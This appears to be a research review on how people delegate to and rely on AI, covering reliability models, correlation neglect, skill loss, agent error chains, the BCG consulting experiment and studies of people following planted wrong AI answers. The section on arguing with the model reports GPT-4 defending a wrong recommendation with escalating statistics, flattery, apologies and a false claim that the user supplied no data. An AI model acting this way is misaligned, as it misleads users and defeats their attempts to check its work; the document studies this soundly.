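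The table also qualifies Gans's best-known result. He treats larger models as having denser knowledge points. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. When the gaps are random, their lengths vary by the same proportion of the average at every density, so scaling leaves relative jaggedness unchanged. But absolute error falls everywhere, and for a user whose tolerance stays fixed, the share of unsafe tasks drops from 39% to 1%. The danger persists only if people respond to better systems by handing over more delicate work. For example, a user who halves *q* each time the density doubles stays in the top row.

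Developers could also target the gaps. In the model, adding a knowledge point in the middle of a gap reduces users' error by an amount proportional to the square of the gap's length, so the longest gap is always the best place to add one. A benchmark with one question per gap would give developers the same credit wherever they added the point.

### Learning where the AI is reliable

Real users are between blind and fully informed, and they learn by trying tasks and checking the results. Gans models this with a Gaussian process, a statistical method in which the result on one task changes the estimates for similar tasks more than for dissimilar ones. The user checks the task they are most unsure about, updates their estimates, and repeats. Uncertainty about the least familiar tasks falls more slowly when more features of a task affect reliability. If reliability is about as rough as a Brownian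 path, halving Gans's upper bound on that uncertainty takes around four times as many checks when one feature matters, and around 2,000 times as many when ten do.

Gans's theorem puts an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains after a given number of checks. It therefore guarantees a minimum speed of learning but doesn't rule out faster learning, so his phrase "speed limit on mastery" isn't quite accurate. His conclusion that people master narrow workflows quickly and open-ended ones slowly is plausible, but the theorem alone doesn't prove it.

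Gans's argument about what happens after an update is more convincing. Cautious users test only the tasks they believe to be safe, so if a new version improves on the others, they never find out and don't benefit. A person who gave up on AI clock-reading in 2025 would be in this position. Gans assumes that an update never makes the AI worse at anything, to show that people can miss out even when exploring doesn't carry that risk.

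### When workers and employers want different things

The people who choose a system are often not the people who use it. Gans assumes that an organisation judges an AI by a benchmark that samples gaps equally, while its workers meet tasks spread evenly along the line. The organisation will then adopt the AI at half the density that would make blind use worthwhile for the workers. Between those two densities, the AI scores well on the benchmark but makes the workers' output worse if they use it blindly.

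Workers may also delegate too much. Suppose that avoiding the effort of doing a task herself is worth 0.25 to the analyst on Gans's scale. She delegates as long as the loss from the AI's errors is below 0.25, but her employer wants her to stop as soon as there is any loss. The employer therefore wants at least 100% of the density required for blind adoption, while she accepts 80%. She may delegate too much even if she knows exactly how often the AI fails, because she saves the effort and her employer bears the loss from its errors.

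This result depends on the assumption that only she benefits from saving effort. If the agent saves her two hours and she spends them on other work for the ministry, her employer benefits too, so some of what looks like over-delegation is efficient. The employer's problem is the saved time that she does not spend on its work.

### How well the assumptions hold up

Gans chose a line and a Brownian path to keep the algebra tractable, and says he isn't aiming for literal realism.

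The inspection paradox requires that people's tasks be spread evenly along the line, regardless of what the AI knows. In practice, people probably ask most often about topics that many others have written about, for which training data are also plentiful. If users were equally likely to land on a short span of the bridge or a long one, the average span they experienced would be 5 metres, and the benchmark would match their experience. Scores on questions as hard as those of the Mathematical Olympiad may even understate how well a system does office work, because few office workers face questions that difficult.

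Knowledge points also suggest a fixed map of where AI succeeds and fails, which fits poorly with the earlier results on repeated runs and reworded prompts. Users cannot locate random failures, however much they explore. More computation also does not always reduce error, although Gans assumes it does when he extends the model to AI systems with a slower reasoning mode. On the optician's charts, more computation made GPT slightly worse.

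The most robust argument doesn't depend on the line or the Brownian path. Whenever a system's reliability varies between tasks and users can't see how it varies, they can't get the system's full value, and they lose the most when the system is on the borderline of being worth using.

### Evidence counted twice

In Gans's model, the user either takes the AI's answer or ignores it. In practice, people often combine advice with what they already think, which creates another source of error. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* that whether advice helps depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has.

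Suppose a doctor is deciding whether a wrist is broken, and scores each piece of evidence so that a positive total means a fracture. A shadow on the X-ray counts +2, and the absence of pain when she presses the spot counts −3. Her total is −1, so she decides there is no fracture. An AI that has seen only the X-ray then reports +2. She should stay at −1, because she has already counted the shadow. If she treats the AI's score as independent evidence and adds it, she reaches +1 and puts a healthy wrist in plaster.

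Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In the model, the person and the AI each hold a set of clues, and the overlap *λ* (a different *λ* from Gans's) is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. A fully rational person allows for the overlap and gives the AI's remaining clues their proper weight. With advice, such a person never does worse than they would alone or than the AI would alone. Advice therefore harms people only when they combine it wrongly with their own view. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also concludes that an informative AI signal can make decisions strictly worse, but only for someone who misjudges the overlap.

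Kong and colleagues describe people by their awareness of the overlap and by their trust, the weight they put on the AI as a multiple of the rational weight. For someone wholly unaware of the overlap, advice from a weak AI can do harm only if

*λ* > 1 − trust/2

The harm requires an overlap above 50% when trust is 1, and above 75% when trust is 0.5. Lower trust thus offers some protection against counting evidence twice. But a less trusting person also makes less use of a strong AI, so the AI alone overtakes the pair sooner.

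In the paper's formulas, consider a person who is right 76% of the time alone, shares 90% of the AI's clues, completely ignores this overlap and has a trust of 1. Any AI that is right less than about 74% of the time lowers her accuracy. Between 74% and 77%, the pair does better than either alone. Above that, the AI does better alone. At worst, with an AI that is right 65% of the time, her accuracy drops only from 76% to 75%. If she also gives the AI twice the proper weight, it drops to 73%. Double-counting can explain why advice fails to help, but a large loss also requires people to overtrust the AI.

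### The test on ChatBench

To test the model, Kong and colleagues used data from ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker had either GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues analysed only the part of the experiment in which workers gave an answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's response and answered again. After dropping cases where the AI didn't settle on an answer, they had 2,199 observations from 315 workers.

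Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% before the AI's advice to 82.4% after it. Those with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but they would have reached 88.4%, the model's own score, by accepting all its answers. Those with Llama reached 79.5%, about the same as Llama's own 78.7%. Workers gave the AI only an estimated 0.285 of the rational weight.

The much-quoted gain of 2.6 percentage points came from replacing workers' final choices with those of a statistical rule, not from adjusting the workers' trust. The researchers applied the rule wherever a worker's first answer differed from the AI's. It picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's usual accuracy on the question. The rule sided with GPT-4o in about 92% of these disagreements, compared with 70% for the workers. This raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still below that of GPT-4o alone. With Llama,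 the same rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The researchers attribute this to workers being able to read and judge Llama's reasoning, while the rule used only the two numbers.

Some of the distrust suggested by the low trust figure could be the blindness in Gans's model. The researchers measured the AI's evidence on each question by running it up to 50 times and recording how often it was right. Workers saw only one response. The trust estimate rests on the assumption that this response conveys the same information, but a person can't tell from a single confident answer whether the AI gets that question right 95% or 55% of the time. Workers who trusted the AI equally on every question would seem to give its evidence too little weight because their choices didn't vary with its accuracy. Such blindness would also fit with the high rate of following wrong outputs in other experiments, since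 it can lead people to rely on an AI too little where it is strong and too much where it is weak.

The data provide little evidence about the harmful case because, at the workers' level of trust, the model predicts harm only when the overlap exceeds 86%. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and about 20% in mathematics, where it was highest. The researchers rejected the hypothesis that workers ignored the overlap entirely, but couldn't determine how aware of it they were. According to Infobae, the researchers attribute the low overlap to different causes in different subjects: workers knew fewer physics equations than an advanced system, but more about human norms. The team next wants to study fields such as radiology, where doctor and machine work from the same image and the overlap might be far larger.

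If it is, the model implies that training an assistant on what its users tend to miss can make it more useful, even if its own accuracy doesn't improve. An agent that checked the analyst's data for errors she never looks for would help her more than one that repeated her regression perfectly.

### When delegation changes the person

So far the person's ability *h* has been fixed. But people improve at what they practise and get worse at what they don't, so delegating now can change how well they decide later. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this as a loop in which skill affects how much a person delegates and delegation affects skill.

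Let *θ* be the person's skill and *θ*ₐ the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and let *p* be the share of tasks the person delegates. Over time,

change in skill = *θ*(1 − *θ*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*]

change in delegation = *κp*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θ*ₐ)²]

In the upper equation, (1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) is learning from the tasks the person still does, which slows as less remains to learn. Δ*pθ* is forgetting, which grows with the share delegated. The lower equation compares the person's expected loss with the AI's, so delegation rises when the AI currently does better and falls when the person does. The constant Δ sets how fast people forget, and *κ* sets how fast they change their habits.

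Two hypothetical analysts, Ana and Ben, both start with a skill of 0.5, equal to the AI's, and Δ is 2. Ana delegates 30% of her tasks and Ben delegates 40%. For Ana, learning (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35) outweighs forgetting (2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30), so her skill rises slightly above the AI's. She notices that she now does better without it and delegates less, which gives her more practice. For Ben, forgetting (0.40) outweighs learning (0.30), so his skill falls below the AI's. He then delegates more and loses more skill. In the long run, Ana delegates nothing and reaches a skill of 1, while Ben delegates everything and his skill falls to 0. An analyst who starts at their level improves by delegating less than a third of tasks and declines by delegating more.

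The loop widens the gap between Ana's and Ben's skill. If neither had changed the share they delegated, Ana's skill would have settled at 0.54 and Ben's at 0.43. The dividing line also depends on skill, and beginners cross to the wrong side of it at lower levels of delegation than experienced people do.

A more capable AI makes Ben's outcome more likely. If the AI's skill were 0.7, Ana's 30% would also be too much, because the limit for someone at her level would be below 18%. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a person who starts out worse than the AI gets better results at first by delegating, but eventually does worse than if they had never had the AI. The more capable the AI, the longer the early advantage can last.

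The second half of the theorem optimistically assumes that anyone who practises long enough becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. If human skill levelled off at 0.8 and the AI's was 0.9, Ben would end up with better results than Ana, and only his unaided judgement would suffer. Whether delegation lowers joint accuracy in the long run therefore depends on whether practised people can outperform the AI at the task. The number of tasks where they can't is growing.

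Other assumptions make the outcome more extreme. People in the model respond only to current results, so they never set aside time to practise in anticipation of losing skill. They also learn nothing from work they delegate. When Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from reading the AI's output, the bad outcome became less extreme but did not disappear. People in the model also delegate tasks at random, so the AI's uneven performance matters only as an average. Someone who delegated only what the AI does well, and practised the rest, would escape much of the problem. Huang and Vishnoi present the equations as a description of possible patterns and haven't fitted them to real behaviour, so the dividing line of a third can't be assumed to apply to an actual analyst. Studies that test people after a period of AI use, covered later, give better evidence of how much skill they really lose.

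It is also unclear how permanent such a loss would be. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) adds social pressure to delegate to a similar pair of equations, and claims that once capability has gone, even removing the AI can't restore it. This is because the equations make the speed of learning proportional to the skill that remains, so a person with exactly none can't start again. But the same analysis finds that capability grows from any positive amount if the person does the work. Reaching half of full skill would take about twice as long from 1% as from 10%. Since everyone who ever learned a skill began without it, the result for exactly zero skill seems to be an artifact of the equations.

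Falling skill can also distort an organisation's measure of AI's benefit. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) gives an example in which performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70. The apparent benefit of AI grows from 10 points to 15, although performance has fallen both with and without it. A manager who tests staff both ways each year but reports only the difference would record this decline as progress.

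### Errors over many steps

An agent's task may involve a hundred choices, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, and all *n* have to succeed, the chance of finishing correctly is *s*ⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes 100 steps without error 37% of the time. To reach 90%, it must get about 99.9% of steps right. Toby Ord found exponential decay of the same form in METR's data on longer tasks.

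Error correction greatly improves the chance of finishing correctly. If the agent notices and repairs nine tenths of its mistakes, the effective failure rate per step drops from 1% to 0.1%, and it finishes correctly about 90% of the time. Taking a majority vote of three attempts at each step would instead bring that to 97%, but only if the attempts fail independently. An agent that misreads a variable's name will probably misread it on all three attempts, and it brings the same misunderstanding to reviewing its own work. This is the overlap problem again, with the agent as its own adviser. A check that works differently, such as running a program to see whether the totals add up, is more useful than a second opinion from the same model.

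The timing of checks also matters. Consider a model in which checks catch every mistake, and the agent then repeats all the steps since the last check. With a single check at the end of a 100-step task, the agent takes an average of 273 steps to finish without a mistake. Checking after every ten steps reduces that average to about 111.

A human checker is less dependable. In the experiment mentioned earlier, people followed 79.8% of the wrong advice they received. If the analyst let through the same share of the agent's wrong steps, and every step she rejected were corrected, the chance of a correct result would rise only from 37% to 45%. The 79.8% figure comes from single pieces of advice, and someone approving a long series of requests may well let through more.

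A person delegating a multi-stage task to an AI agent would do better to check less of the work and choose which stages to check. When every stage has to succeed, improving the weakest one usually raises the overall success rate the most. For example, if three stages succeed 90%, 90% and 60% of the time, the whole task succeeds 49% of the time. Improving the weakest stage by ten percentage points raises that to 57%, while improving either of the others by ten points raises it to 54%.

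But the weakest stage may change. Heydari simulated a workflow of this kind in which review is scarce and also develops the abilities of both people and AI, so the best place to review keeps moving. Allocating review according to current abilities produced more than the best schedule fixed in advance. A simple priority rule kept nearly all of that gain. An organisation could follow such a rule, but it would have to keep measuring how well its people and agents handle each stage.

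## The consulting experiment that named the jagged frontier

Applying these models requires numbers from people doing real work, and the best-known come from management consultants. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG). About half worked on tasks where the researchers expected AI to help, and the rest worked on a task where the researchers expected it to mislead. The article is from 2026, but the experiment used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, which is now several generations old.

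### How the experiment worked

The participants were early-career consultants who made up about 7% of the BCG consultants who don't manage others. BCG takes around 1% of applicants, so they were unusually able, and they were working in their own field. BCG collected the data, and three of the article's nine authors worked there.

The researchers gave 385 consultants a product-development assignment and the other 373 a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI to provide a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do their main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it well. The AI ran on a company platform that resembled ChatGPT and recorded every prompt and reply.

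Participants had reason to try hard. Anyone who made an honest effort earned a credit towards BCG's annual bonus, the worst 5% lost it, and supervisors heard about the best 20%. BCG rewarded quality within the allotted time and gave nothing extra for finishing early.

The researchers tested the assignments several times beforehand to make sure that they fell on either side of the frontier. They counted product development as inside because simple prompts got useful, high-quality answers from GPT-4. For the outside task, they wanted something that consultants would do well but that GPT-4 would get wrong if someone just pasted in the instructions. Their preregistration, the plan filed before collecting data, mentioned neither a jagged frontier nor the details of the tasks, so outsiders have to trust their account of these tests.

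### Inside the frontier

Consultants had 18 tasks for taking a shoe for a neglected market or sport from first idea to launch. The tasks included proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, drafting a press release and writing an inspiring memo to employees. An executive at a large footwear company confirmed that the tasks covered nearly all of the company's own process.

Business students marked each answer from 1 to 10, with three marks per answer. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4. Those with GPT-4 scored 29.9% higher, and those who also had the overview scored 33.9% higher. BCG's own report, *How People Create and Destroy Value with Generative AI*, had earlier given the gain as 40%. Consultants with AI finished 91% to 93% of the tasks, compared with 82% for those without it. That is a gain of ten percentage points, or 12.2% more tasks.

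The consultants who used AI were also faster. The last of the 18 tasks, outlining a 2,500-word article, was meant to keep everyone busy until time ran out, so the researchers measured how long people took to reach it. Consultants took 84 minutes without AI and 61 to 65 minutes with it, about 25.1% less on average.

The graders may simply have liked GPT-4's fluent prose, so the researchers checked the results in several ways. Allowing for spelling and grammar mistakes hardly changed them. Three design students with footwear experience then marked all 18 answers again and found somewhat larger gains, of 36% to 39%. The gains were smaller, at 12% to 14%, when design students rated the creativity of each shoe idea separately. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on one set of graders, though its size depends considerably on what they judge.

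Weaker consultants seem to have gained most. According to Harvard Business School, people in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 31% with AI, and people in the upper half by 11%. But these figures compare AI users' scores on the shoe tasks with their own baseline scores, and some people in the lower half had presumably done worse than usual on the baseline. They would have improved relative to the others even without AI (regression to the mean). The effect could be large here, because consultants who scored a point higher on the baseline scored only about 0.17 points higher on the shoe tasks.

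Other experiments had different results on who benefits from AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite one on law exams, in which AI helped weak students a great deal but made strong students do worse. They also cite one on small businesses in Kenya, in which strong owners gained from AI advice and weak ones lost.

The design also leaves out one of the three baselines from section 1, GPT-4 working alone, so the scores don't show whether the consultants improved on its answers. If GPT-4's unedited answers would also have scored about 5.8, the consultants added nothing to the quality of the work.

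### The brand case

The other consultants worked on a case adapted from the ones BCG uses in job interviews. A fictional company owns three clothing brands, and its chief executive wants to know which has the most potential for growth and how to improve it. The consultants received a spreadsheet of financial data, along with notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the conclusion to draw from it. GPT-4 tended to recommend the wrong brand even when given the instructions, the data and the interviews.

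| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence, marked from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across the two AI groups, 65% of participants chose the right brand, 19 percentage points lower than without AI. The article's abstract describes them as "19% less likely" to be correct, but a drop from 84.5% to 65% is a relative fall of about 23%. The abstract's 12.2% gain in completed tasks is a relative figure, so the two numbers are on different scales.

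Consultants using GPT-4 did better than the AI alone but worse than consultants working without it. The break-even formula gives a rough estimate of how often they followed the AI. If GPT-4 always favoured the wrong brand, and consultants who rejected its answer did as well as those without it, then about 16% of the GPT-4 group and 29% of the group with the overview accepted its answer. Both figures are far below the 79.8% rate at which people accepted wrong advice in the experiment cited earlier. Most of these consultants rejected the wrong answer, but enough accepted it to make access to AI a clear disadvantage.

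The group given an overview of prompting did worst. The gap of nearly 11 points between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to about 22 points, so it could be chance. But the group with the overview also spent less time on the case, and chance is a poor explanation for that difference. The overview may have made people better at getting GPT-4 to do the analysis, which left them less reason to study the interviews. The same overview improved quality on the shoe tasks. If the effect is real, teaching people to prompt well makes them use AI more fully, whether or not it is good at the task.

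### Wrong answers that read well

The recommendation scores in the bottom row of the table may matter more to employers than the results in the top row. BCG consultants and business students marked each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, without knowing which brand was right. AI users scored 18% higher than the control group, and those who also received the overview scored 25% higher.

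AI raised the ratings of wrong recommendations as well as right ones. Without AI, right recommendations averaged just under 6.0 and wrong ones 5.3. Adding the article's estimated effects of AI brings the average for wrong recommendations to around 7, so they read better than right ones written without AI. A chief executive who chose between memos by how well they were argued would often pick the wrong recommendation.

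Only 20 people got the case wrong without AI, while 85 got it wrong with AI. Some of those 85 were presumably good consultants who would have been right on their own, and good consultants may write better memos with or without AI. That could explain part of the difference in scores among people who got it wrong. It can't explain why the AI groups scored higher overall, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random.

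The marks for coherence also raise a doubt about the shoe tasks. If graders had judged the brand case like the shoe tasks, for quality and without an answer key, AI would have appeared to help there too. Grading the shoe tasks for quality was reasonable because they have no single right answer. But an invented figure, such as the size of the climbing shoe market, might barely have lowered the mark of a well-written answer. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take the design students' agreement as strong evidence that AI text wasn't fooling the graders. That agreement is good evidence about the ideas, but less so about the facts.

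### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

Averages for the AI groups cover very different ways of working. Steven Randazzo and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original experiment, studied the logs of the 244 consultants who had GPT-4 for the brand case. In their working paper, "Cyborgs, Centaurs and Self-Automators" (2025), they describe three types of users, classified by whether the person or the AI decided what to do and how to do it. Four of the researchers summarise the paper in a magazine article, *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026).

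- Cyborgs (60%) chose what to do but let GPT-4 shape much of how they did it. They talked to it throughout, split the case into steps, added data, objected to answers and asked it to check its work.
- Centaurs (14%) kept both decisions. They did the analysis themselves and used GPT-4 for background, methods and polishing their own text.
- Self-automators (27%) handed over both decisions. They put the whole case into one or two prompts and changed little or nothing in the reply.

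*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked GPT-4 how to calculate an industry's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then did the calculation in Excel. In this report's terms, centaurs took advice, cyborgs delegated but checked the work, and self-automators delegated with almost no checking. According to the same account, 44% of self-automators submitted GPT-4's output without changing a word. That is about one in eight of all the participants who had the AI, and their bonuses depended on the result.

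Centaurs chose the right brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones, Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management.

The evidence that everyone should work like a centaur is weak. Only about 34 participants were centaurs, and they chose to work that way, so they may have been better or more careful analysts to begin with. The task also favoured them, because the researchers had picked a case that GPT-4 got wrong, and people who leave less of the analysis to GPT-4 will tend to do better on such a case. The ranking might have been reversed on the shoe tasks. A fairer test would assign people at random to a way of working and give them tasks from both sides of the frontier without saying which was which.

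### Arguing with the model

Checking GPT-4's answers did not always protect the cyborgs from its mistakes. Candelon and colleagues report that some asked GPT-4 to verify its own answer and were persuaded by a confident argument for the wrong brand. Randazzo and colleagues studied these exchanges in a second working paper, "GenAI as a Power Persuader" (2025), which covers 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output.

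Walsh describes in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* how GPT-4's replies escalated as consultants questioned its answers. The first reply to a challenge usually contained more statistics in support of the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, the replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of more effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and friendly feeling. One reply included an apology "for the confusion", followed by a suggestion that the consultant hadn't supplied any financial data. The researchers call this pattern persuasion bombing.

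It makes sense that a chatbot would defend an answer when asked to. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer, and that a student might also stand by an approach that a professor disliked. He also points out that the model was the 2023 version of GPT-4, and doubts that the case has a correct answer.

That last doubt is reasonable about business cases in general but weaker for this one, because 84.5% of the consultants without AI chose the same brand after reading the same materials. Even someone who thinks the official answer is debatable has to explain why consultants randomly given access to GPT-4 chose it much less often.

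The persuasion study provides weaker evidence about cause and effect. It shows what GPT-4 wrote when people challenged it, but it can't show how many would have kept the wrong answer if the replies had been plain and neutral. Some may have kept it because they were short of time or because the spreadsheet seemed to support it. In any case, rereading the interviews would have been a better check than asking the model whether it was sure, since a model tends to repeat its own misreadings.

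### How far the results reach

The 19-point fall comes from one task, chosen because consultants did it well and GPT-4 did it badly. It doesn't measure how much AI harms difficult work in general, though people often cite it that way. The experiment shows that such tasks exist in ordinary professional work and that able, motivated people don't reliably recognise them. It doesn't estimate how common they are, which a firm would need to know before deciding whether AI helps it overall. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that having only one task outside the frontier is an inherent limitation.

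The two assignments differ in form as well as in how well GPT-4 could do them. One consists of 18 short, open-ended pieces of writing, and the other is a single long problem with a hidden catch. The researchers designed them to be of comparable complexity, but the article doesn't report that consultants found them equally hard. This weakens the claim that the tasks seemed similarly difficult to consultants, which is part of the definition of a jagged frontier. Consultants might have guessed that a chatbot would be better at writing press releases than at spotting the catch in a long problem, although many evidently didn't act on such a guess.

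The setting also limits the results. BCG encouraged the use of AI, and 97.6% of those who had it used it at least once. In firms where AI is optional, users would be self-selected. BCG rewarded quality over speed. Where pay depends on speed, the seven to 12 minutes that AI users saved on the brand case would be worth money, and people might check the AI's output even less.

GPT-4's age is a bigger problem. The article reports no results from a newer model, and its extra checks regrade the original answers instead of repeating the experiment with new people. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out, and the brand case may well have done so. But even the best agent failed most attempts at the tax test described earlier, which also depends on noticing easily missed details. Running the case many times on current models would show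 whether they solve it, and would be far cheaper than recruiting another 373 consultants. If they do, a repeat of the experiment would probably find that AI improves accuracy on this case, and researchers would need a new case to study what people do when the AI is wrong.

An agent would also change what the consultant does. In 2023, consultants had to decide what to put into the chat window and what to ask. An agent could open the spreadsheet and interviews and write the memo itself, so a consultant might never read the interviews, which contained the decisive details. Self-automators come closest to this, but they at least handled the material as they copied it across. Agents could therefore increase the risk that Dell'Acqua and colleagues call "falling asleep at the wheel", a phrase from Dell'Acqua's earlier experiment with recruiters, or reduce it if they rarely miss those details. The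 2023 experiment can't show which effect is more likely because it tested only chat.

The experiment provides the least evidence about how well people judge without AI. Candelon and colleagues claim that centaurs deepened their professional expertise, that cyborgs learned to work with AI while keeping the expertise they had, and that self-automators gained neither kind of skill. Their evidence comes from logs of a single task and interviews after it, and the consultants didn't take a later test without AI. The claim about self-automators is plausible, since someone who pastes in a case and submits the reply probably learns little from it. But missing an hour's practice on one fictional company probably did little harm to their skills, and a centaur who looked up a growth formula may have forgotten it by the following week.

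## Controlled experiments on following wrong AI advice

The consultants' brand case was a single problem that GPT-4 happened to get wrong. To study wrong advice on many questions, psychologists choose which answers the AI will get wrong, then measure how often people accept those answers and how well people would have done without the AI.

### Puzzles with planted answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five. Each question came with a chat window running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting one, chosen at random,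 with a short, confident explanation. Participants could use the chat or ignore it, and typed in their own answers.

The first study had 359 participants, 121 of whom had no AI. The others opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed the AI's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The break-even examples in the section on theory use these two rates.

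| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and giving the right answer | 71.0% |
| AI available and giving the wrong answer | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, because the planted answer was the mistake many people make unaided. The drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better guide, but it covers all those questions, and people saw the wrong answer on only 52.8% of them. If an unopened chat window has no effect, then for every 100 planted errors people saw, they followed about 80 and lost about 27 answers they would otherwise have got right. Those 27 are still more than half of the right answers they could have expected to give, a much larger share than the consultants with GPT-4 lost.

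Access to GPT-4o raised people's average accuracy from 45.8% to roughly 51%, even though its answers were right only about half the time. On these figures, an assistant would have helped if it was right more than about 36% of the time. The break-even formula gives a higher threshold, 42%, probably because people who knew the answer were more likely to reject wrong advice.

Access to AI raised participants' confidence more than their accuracy. Those without AI were 65.3% confident in their answers on average, about 20 percentage points above their accuracy. Those with AI were 77.0% confident, about 26 points above theirs, and their confidence didn't fall significantly when more of the advice was wrong. In a later study, Shaw and Nave asked for a confidence rating after every question, and participants were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice.

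Some people resisted wrong advice better than others. Participants one standard deviation above average in trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. Those one standard deviation above average on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, had about a quarter of the average participant's odds. People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy effortful thinking, also got more questions right when the AI was wrong, partly because they asked it less often. Once they had opened the chat, they weren't reliably better at rejecting its errors.

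These are correlations, and the one with intelligence has a simple explanation. Someone who can solve the puzzle can notice that 10 cents is wrong without being especially resistant to AI advice.

Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across their three studies, they classify 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted a wrong AI as surrender. But they count every case in which someone followed the AI's error, whether or not the person thought about it. Someone who had already reached the same wrong answer made an ordinary mistake, which the AI then confirmed. Shaw and Nave didn't collect people's answers before they consulted the AI, so they can't separate such mistakes from surrender.

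The second study suggests that haste isn't the main reason people follow wrong advice. Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per question, which lowered their unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Chat users followed wrong advice about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), but the limit made them worse at finding the right answer after rejecting the wrong one.

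### Saying "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer, which matters when a wrong answer is worse than no answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice, with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People rarely write about such details online, so language models have little text to learn from. The model used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered the questions wrong. Some live requests failed in the first experiment, and the researchers used recorded wrong answers in the rest.

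Participants could leave any question blank or write that they didn't know. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. Three larger experiments added paid groups, in which participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

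| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the payment | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Advice on request, with reminders of the payment | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
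| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Advice shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The unpaid groups in the reminder experiment saw no reminders. Pooling the unpaid groups, the researchers found that people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. They write in their abstract that confidence "nearly doubled", which fits the paid groups in the one experiment that measured it, where confidence rose from 37.7 to 73.5 on a 100-point scale. In the unpaid groups it rose from 29.6 to 75.9, roughly two and a half times as high.

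The drop in right answers is the more worrying result, because it shows that people gave up answers they knew or could have guessed. If the AI had only supplied wrong answers to questions they would have left blank, they would have given as many right answers as before.

It is less clear that AI made people worse at recognising their own ignorance, which is how Marcoccia and colleagues interpret the fall in "I don't know" responses. The payment scheme made answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so it was sensible for participants to answer if they expected the AI to be right most of the time. That expectation was wrong in this experiment, but understandable. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed the hardest question but were often right on the others. Misplaced trust in the AI could explain most of the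 fall. Marcoccia and colleagues list trust as one possible mechanism, and acknowledge that they haven't tested what happens when the advice is usually correct.

### Money and feedback

Paying for accuracy helped a little. In the experiment with reminders, people who stood to gain or lose money asked the AI about an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid people. They also declined more often and got more right. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but it didn't in any of the three experiments.

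But the paid groups still did much worse with AI than without it. Under the payment rule, the average participant in the reminder experiment would have lost about three cents over six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it. Almost all of the difference comes from participants using AI to answer questions they would have done better to leave blank or answer themselves.

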